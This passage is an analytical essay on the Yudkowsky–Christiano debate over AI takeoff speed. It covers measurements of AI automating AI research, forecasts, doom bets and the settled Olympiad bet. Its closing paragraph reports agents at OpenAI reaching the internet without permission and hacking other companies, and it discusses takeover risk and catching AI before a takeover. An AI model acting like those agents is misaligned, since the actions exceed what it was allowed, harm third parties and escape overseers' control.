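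In 2021, Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view implied that AI would pass quickly from much worse than humans to much better, whereas he himself expected it to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. In a 2025 exchange, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". Another participant asked whether current systems really deserve the first description, since they may lack whatever gives humans their power over the world. That is a fair question about how dangerous these systems are, but AI has still taken years to pass through the human range on most tasks that people have measured.

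### AI doing AI research

Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research "gradually, before the end of the world". When Christiano mentioned AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said this sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, "hence doesn't happen", but he did not want to be definite until he understood what it meant. Yudkowsky also said he would not be surprised if nobody had used a powerful prototype to automate large parts of AI research, because earlier versions had not been good enough or big companies had not adopted them.

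A week later Christiano put a number on his argument that a slower foom would come before a fast one. He guessed that the time an AI would need to foom on its own would halve each year, so an AI that could foom in two years would come about thirteen years before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. Cotra summarized Yudkowsky's position on everything between two hours and two years as "who knows".

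In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the estimate could be wrong in the same direction every month. Such a bias is less likely to explain the rise than the level, unless newer models give higher ratings for the same work.

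Leading a quarter of the work does not by itself make research much faster. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. A larger gain requires AI to also help with the remaining work, including deciding what to try. The Next Web reports that Anthropic tested this kind of decision by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was as good or better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. The test may overstate Claude's ability, because researchers are more likely than usual to go wrong at difficult points.

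OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted that month, OpenAI said it had met the goal. Until June, its agents had worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' work.

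In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) estimated that agents had completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, twice the 23 percent in March. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

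Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so these percentages do not measure the share of research that AI can do. The success rate understates progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Its researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but part of the increase could be due to their having far more computing power than in 2025.

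Christiano's standard for things getting "crazy" was Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over a working year. The heaviest users used $23,000 worth a day. Even if 5,000 researchers at one company all used that much, the bill would be about $29 billion a year. Automation has started earlier and more cheaply than Christiano's example suggests, which leaves less time for AI to transform the economy before research speeds up.

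### One laboratory at double speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct measurement so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this more broadly, as Anthropic developing AI twice as quickly as a year ago.

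Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave only 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and called that judgment substantially uncertain.

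In Christiano's account, takeoff starts when AI doubles the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano replied that he meant overall progress across the entire field, with all the real bottlenecks included. METR estimates that one company is close to that point but the field as a whole is not.

This is better evidence for the gradual forecast than any of the coding figures, because Yudkowsky thought large-scale automation of AI research might well never happen before the end. If he would have given it even odds, the likelihood ratio is about 2. This evidence is not independent of the revenue evidence, because the same coding agents produced much of both.

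In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Whether the acceleration will compound is a separate question, but if it does, she calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

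Yudkowsky's nuclear pile is a rough model of this. If AI contributes *k* further improvements for each one made, progress is 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast as people would manage alone, and it runs away when *k* reaches 1. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses 1.2 as a possible speed-up for May 2026 and 1.7 for November, which correspond to *k* values of 0.17 and 0.41. If *k* kept rising at that rate, it would reach 1 in early 2028. Two guesses are far too little to support a date, but they show how a modest speed-up can come fairly shortly before a runaway one.

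### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have a team of the world's best ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029.

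They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80 percent of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This is a bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power, which doesn't grow when employees work faster. METR said it would not be surprised if overall progress was really 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. The same calculation would then give 1.2 or 2.4 for AI's part.

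The group used several methods to convert the speed-up into a date. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its work is automated gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The median date is February 2027 among runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. These estimates are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic and most extend a trend that is less than two years old.

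The earlier model gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, so either the model or the measurement is badly wrong. When the forecasters graded *AI 2027* early in 2026, they found AI's contribution to research well behind the scenario, largely because they had lowered their estimate of its 2025 level. They now put it five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland has pointed out that nobody can observe this contribution directly, so every estimate of it is an educated guess.

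The group had already changed its methods twice that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the group had thought. By August, the group wanted a better measure, because nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), it preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers and to project the growth in the amount by which that speed-up exceeds 1. If the speed-up is 1.2 and the excess doubles every six months, the speed-up is 1.4 after six months and 4.2 after two years. Redwood Research was more cautious in 2026, putting the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent.

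All these dates assume that companies don't slow down on purpose, which already looks doubtful. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). Such measures may slow research less than they seem to. When OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model in August, the computing power devoted to that class of model fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the drop by moving to other models.

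### Leads and unreleased models

Christiano thought that heavy investment would make it hard for any one project to get far ahead. Yudkowsky would not rule out another lead like DeepMind's in 2021. The longest clear lead since then was probably OpenAI's with GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released in March 2023. OpenAI's main rivals caught up in early 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. A typical lead has therefore lasted months, as Christiano would expect.

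It is unclear from METR's figures whether Anthropic is now pulling away from other companies. Progress in its models seems to be accelerating more than in the field as a whole, but METR notes that earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Yudkowsky's prediction that prototypes would be well ahead of products has held up better. GPT-4 existed for seven months before the public could use it. In August 2026, while still training models of the Astra class, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a startup's research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a quantum-computing conjecture from 2008 on the third day of a run. The model was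 not secret, since an outside company was using it, but it was stronger than the models customers were buying.

Outsiders can't measure this gap well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but it gives companies the most reason to hide the best early evidence about takeoff.

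A lead of a few months may also come to matter more. If a laboratory releases a new model every six months and AI makes research ten times as fast, each release will contain five years of progress at the old pace. Researchers at the laboratory would see continuous improvement, while everyone else would see a few large jumps. If the laboratory also kept its best model for its own research because computing power was scarce, the public might not see the model until it was far better than anything on sale. So even if Christiano is right about how research speeds up, gradual automation inside a laboratory could have an abrupt effect outside it.

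### Why research speeds up before the economy does

World output responds late to AI because so many people contribute to it, whereas only a few thousand people do leading AI research. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers and 3.1 agent-workdays for each researcher workday, as OpenAI had in August 2026. Its agents then work as many hours as 6,200 people, which is enough to change how the laboratory works. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, so the same agents would increase its labor by less than 0.0002%.

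New abilities also reach AI research before the rest of the economy. A laboratory can use a new agent as soon as it works, without waiting for a customer, a regulator or a sales department. Yudkowsky's argument that bureaucracy might keep economic output on trend therefore hardly applies to a company automating its own programming.

If the AI Futures Project is right, METR's measurement came about a year before the superhuman researcher. A year is short notice, but if AI output grows tenfold a year, waiting for world economic growth to reach 10 percent gives no useful warning. Coding agents were an earlier but less specific sign, because useful coding tools would also exist if AI never automated research.

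### Whether takeoff has begun

In 2025 people were arguing about whether these developments meant that takeoff had started. One forum commenter thought it hadn't, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had had no discernible effect on it, so there had been little chance to learn whether takeoff would be slow. Another replied that people used to define takeoff as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, but that reality had been messier. Existing systems beat most people at some things, fail at others, and already make programmers and mathematicians more productive, so this commenter thought takeoff had begun, but under conditions that nobody had modeled.

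The first commenter answered that Christiano's claim was about society. Christiano had expected incredibly powerful AI to arrive in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening". The commenter argued that the world was clearly not like that yet, so if takeoff had already begun, or if superhuman AI was only a few years away, the takeoff was fast in Christiano's sense. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly remarked on how strange it was that daily life "just kept going" after computers learned to hold a conversation, though it drew no conclusion about takeoff.

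The argument is stronger now than in 2025. Suppose the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2029. The preceding four years would be 2025 through 2028, and output has grown by only about 3 percent in each of the first two. To double over all four, it would have to grow 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right and overwhelming effects follow soon after, Christiano will almost certainly lose the doubling test, even though AI research has sped up gradually, as he expected.

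In a separate exchange, another commenter said the smooth progress so far had only mildly surprised him, because people who predicted a sharp break expected it once AI could do AI research and improve itself. He was willing to bet at two to one that Christiano's doubling would not come first. When his opponent pointed out that AI was already doing AI research, the commenter agreed that a tiny bit of this was happening, but thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of it.

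The opponent also couldn't imagine a magical threshold between AI doing 99.99 percent of his work and AI doing all of it. There may not be one, but weak links hold back research as they do the economy. If AI does its part instantly, automating half of research at most doubles its speed, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the maximum speedup from 100 times to 1,000 times. Computing power would also limit the speedup, but steady automation could still bring most of the acceleration at the very end.

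## Bets that could be settled before the end

The commenter who offered two-to-one odds against Christiano's doubling would have to pay if world output doubled in four years, but if superhuman AI killed everyone first, he would be right and nobody would be left to pay him. Refusing to bet on extinction therefore shows little about what a person believes. To avoid this problem, the optimist can pay in advance, or the two sides can bet on an earlier event that both will live to see.

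### Payment in advance

The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) made the best-known prepaid bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, and neither man may argue that we live in a simulation or that an AI is fooling everyone. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

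Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of 5.5 percent a year after inflation. Caplan saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

Sumner was mostly right. Neither a bank nor Caplan could collect after the end of the world, so which deal is cheaper depends on the interest rate and not on the chance of doom. Someone paying 10 percent above inflation on a credit card in 2017 should have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet even if they were certain that the world would survive. But someone who could borrow $100 until 2030 at 2 percent above inflation should have preferred the ordinary loan even if they were nearly certain of doom, because they would owe only about $129, adjusted for inflation, instead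 of $200.

Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong belief. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan had won all of his bets. He joked that he was exploiting Caplan's talent for winning by getting him to bet on the world's survival. But he added that survival until 2030 "seemed like the most I could reasonably ask", and that people might draw conclusions from that.

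Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. With less than four years to run, Colbourn is in effect borrowing at over 19 percent a year, a much higher rate than in the first bet, so this bet is better evidence that he is worried. Colbourn also took the pessimist's side of a larger bet that runs to the end of 2027, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn thought that general AI was at most five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of causing doom. His opponent put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million per year.

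Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that pessimists would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but less fair to someone who gives doom a 35 percent chance and so has a 65 percent chance of having to repay the debt.

These bets do little to settle the dispute about takeoff because they are about whether AI kills everyone by a certain date, not how abruptly it arrives. Christiano also thinks catastrophe is quite possible, so he and Yudkowsky could reasonably take the same side. If people are still here in 2030, Caplan will collect, but the sharp-break forecast will not be refuted because it has no date. Payment in advance also gives the pessimist only money, since nobody will be left to credit him if he is right.

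### Early signs

Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, depends on world economic output instead. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if he has a one-in-six chance of winning. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in twenty years.

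This bet could settle whether AI transforms the economy, but not whether the takeoff is gradual or abrupt, because Karnofsky would be paid in either case as long as people survived. If everyone died, he would also win, since output would fall by more than half, but he could not be paid.

In 2021 a reader of the published debate suggested a bet that would better distinguish the two views. Yudkowsky had guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. The reader proposed betting on whether humanity would survive for at least a month after the first fully self-driving car was on the road. Because Yudkowsky would win only if everyone died, no one could collect on the bet unless he lost.

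Christiano tried to fix this by proposing a bet on growth in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post he wrote in February 2022. Yudkowsky had listed three things he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers earning $10 million a year, a four-year doubling of the world economy before the end, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth, but he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he expected people to face the danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model.

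He gave a 25 percent chance that the economy would grow by more than 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible and agree that the growth came from automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win as soon as the end looked too close to allow four such years. This could happen, for example, if the economy grew by 50 percent in a year after growing by less than 10 percent the year before, or if it became clear that AI research would reach its final stage before the economy had time to grow.

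Christiano found his rule "kind of unsatisfying" because Yudkowsky would not get paid until right before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions, and could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. A later deadline would raise Christiano's probability but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. A higher growth threshold might separate the two views better, but Christiano was less confident that growth would pass it.

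The conditions do look arbitrary when applied to the simple additive model, in which AI output is added to human output. If AI output grew tenfold every year, world growth could go from 4 percent to 14 percent to 100 percent. That is about as abrupt as smooth progress can look, but it would not satisfy the first example, because 14 percent is more than 10. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, growth is ordinary until everyone dies within seconds, so the first example never applies. He could win only if both men agreed beforehand that the end was near, and his scenario gives them no particular reason to agree. He never put a number on the growth bet, so nobody can score it.

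### How the Olympiad bet arose

To bet, Yudkowsky and Christiano needed an event that Yudkowsky thought was more likely than Christiano did and that could happen while everyone was still alive. They found one in the comments on their published debate in November 2021. Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything. Yudkowsky said he might be more optimistic about AI that proves theorems, because it might produce amazing demonstrations, not because it would be profitable. He asked what Christiano thought such AI would be unable to do within five years.

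Christiano named the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Researchers had already proposed a "grand challenge" to build an AI that could win a gold medal, and Christiano thought such an AI was significantly more than five years away.

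Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI solved theorem-proving problems in 2023 and the grand challenge in 2024. Christiano put the chance of success in 2024 at about 1 percent, then raised it to 2, and gave less than 4 percent for success by the end of 2025. When another commenter mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8 percent by 2025, Yudkowsky doubled that figure and said his probability was at least 16 percent.

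Christiano then looked up past problems and medal thresholds. He found that solving four of the six problems was enough for gold more often than he remembered from his time at the contest in 2008, so he raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8 percent. He kept 4 percent for an AI solving the hardest problem, which he defined as problem 6, or in some cases problem 3.

### Conditions and announced updates

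The final bet was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the grand challenge's time limits. Christiano gave this less than an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. Yudkowsky refused to make the bet depend on the challenge's rule that developers must publish the AI's code, because he was forecasting what the technology could do, not what companies would release. Christiano didn't care about that rule either.

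Yudkowsky and Christiano left the deadline ambiguous. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the contest in July. Shortly before the 2025 contest, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained what he would accept. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but it had to submit a single answer to each problem and would get no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best. He would let a company grade its own AI as long as the result looked defensible. If the rules had allowed attempts until December, he would have put the probability at 10 percent instead of 8.

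In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also stated beforehand how he would change his mind if he lost, which is unusual for a bet. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40. He might also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, his term for something close to a sharp break, from 30 to 50 percent. A gold medal would suggest to him that takeoff is limited by how hard people try and by other facts about society, rather than by slow, smooth scaling.

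Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent if an AI won gold would change the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, so he treated a win as evidence for a hard takeoff with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Since he gave gold an 8 percent chance overall, his estimates imply that it was about 13 percent likely if takeoff would be hard and 6 percent likely if not. To be consistent, he should also have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff slightly, to about 28 percent, if no AI won gold.

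Christiano's bet scores only a little over 1 percent on the Forecasting Research Institute's scale as a test of hard takeoff, because he thought he would very probably win and would learn almost nothing from winning.

### The scoring

The score is the logarithm, in base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Ratio | Credit |
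|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | log₂ 1.095 = 0.13 bits to Christiano |

By his own probabilities, each man stood to gain a little on average. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

Christiano urged Yudkowsky to state a higher number if he had one. At 30 percent, Yudkowsky would have gained 1.9 bits if an AI won, and Christiano would have gained 0.39 bits if none did. Yudkowsky didn't revise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16 percent.

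One bit means that someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man had worked hard on the question, and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the claim to a footnote. Both men made their forecasts after a few hours' thought at most, so it would be a mistake to treat the bit as a score of their theories of AI.

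A larger collection of bets would have provided more evidence. Christiano had earlier imagined eight bets, each on an event that he thought 4 percent likely and Yudkowsky thought 12 percent likely. The evidence would favor Christiano's view by a factor of 2 if none of the events happened, and Yudkowsky's by about 1.6 if exactly one did. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make surprising predictions too, but found none that would be settled in time.

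### The result

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a geometry program, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. It took up to three days on some problems, so Christiano would not have lost even with the extra point. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

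Just before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), traders on the prediction market gave Yudkowsky's side of the bet a 45 percent chance. That July, OpenAI said that an experimental language model had scored 35 points out of 42. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind also scored 35, and the contest's own graders confirmed that result.

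Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Gold required 35 points, so they had no margin for error.

Yudkowsky said on the same prediction market that he expected the two of them to work out how their debate had settled. The market later resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming", according to a commenter on Christiano's post, so Yudkowsky gets his one bit. Christiano's 4 percent forecast about the hardest problem also held up, since problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics and neither system solved it. Yudkowsky, however, never gave a probability for that.

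### How much the gold medals showed

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet would be a poor test of most of what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It provided little evidence about whether trends continue, because there was almost no trend to extend. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had little economic value, so a surprise there would not contradict his claims that progress is smooth in crowded fields or that huge investment comes before takeoff. He also thought he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods.

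Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano added two explanations for his low number. He said that people overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with. If someone makes a hundred forecasts and an opponent chooses one to bet on, it will probably be one of the worst. But Christiano didn't use this as his main excuse. He said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

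Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals taught people very little because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. The coach of the American team rates problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five that the systems solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A normal contest has two hard problems, but this contest had only one. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models had only one submission and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap.

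One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of a harder olympiad, anticipated such a result in 2022. He pointed out that in some years a specialized AI could score 35 without coming close to solving the hard combinatorics problem. Christiano agreed that this was plausible. He had feared that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get lucky in an easy year.

The 2025 result was more impressive than that, because the winning systems were language models and OpenAI said it had used general-purpose methods. Epoch AI's argument is also about what people learned in July 2025, whereas the bet covers everything since 2021. Raising a probability from 8 percent to 100 percent takes about 3.6 doublings, and raising it from 8 to 45 percent, the market's figure just before the contest, takes 2.5. So about two-thirds of the surprise came before the contest, as AI got better at mathematics,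 and Yudkowsky deserves credit for that part too.

The medals are much stronger evidence that AI was improving quickly than that takeoff will be abrupt. The best score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, which looks like fast, fairly steady progress. AI systems have since proved research conjectures that had been open for years, so the medals were an early sign of broad improvement. Fast progress does indirectly support the sharp-break forecast, because it leaves less time for a four-year doubling.

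Christiano had said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, which is what happened. A likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in favor of a sharp break seems reasonable, instead of the 2.3 that his original numbers imply. That would raise someone's probability of a sharp break from 30 percent to about 36 percent.

### What the two men have said since

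In 2022 Christiano expected that losing the bet would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 to 40 percent. His views on timing have since moved much further. In November 2026 he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. The medals can explain only a small part of this change, and in the interview he pointed to the growing automation of AI research. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

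Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also quotes Christiano as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Christiano was talking about how well people would cope with superintelligence arriving so soon, not about whether AI's abilities would jump, so the remark is not the concession to Yudkowsky that it sounds like. Mowshowitz thought that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

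It is also hard to tell whether Christiano made the move from 30 to 50 percent on hard takeoff. When he revised his odds on the doubling test, he moved toward Yudkowsky's view by thinking a narrow loss more likely, but away from it by thinking a complete skipping of the intermediate stages less likely.

Yudkowsky has turned to incidents of AI misbehavior as evidence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission that spring and were hacking other companies by July. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano could have bet on how often developers would catch an AI doing such things before one succeeded in taking over. That bet would have tested their disagreement about warning signs more directly than a mathematics contest did, and either man could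 have won it before a takeover.
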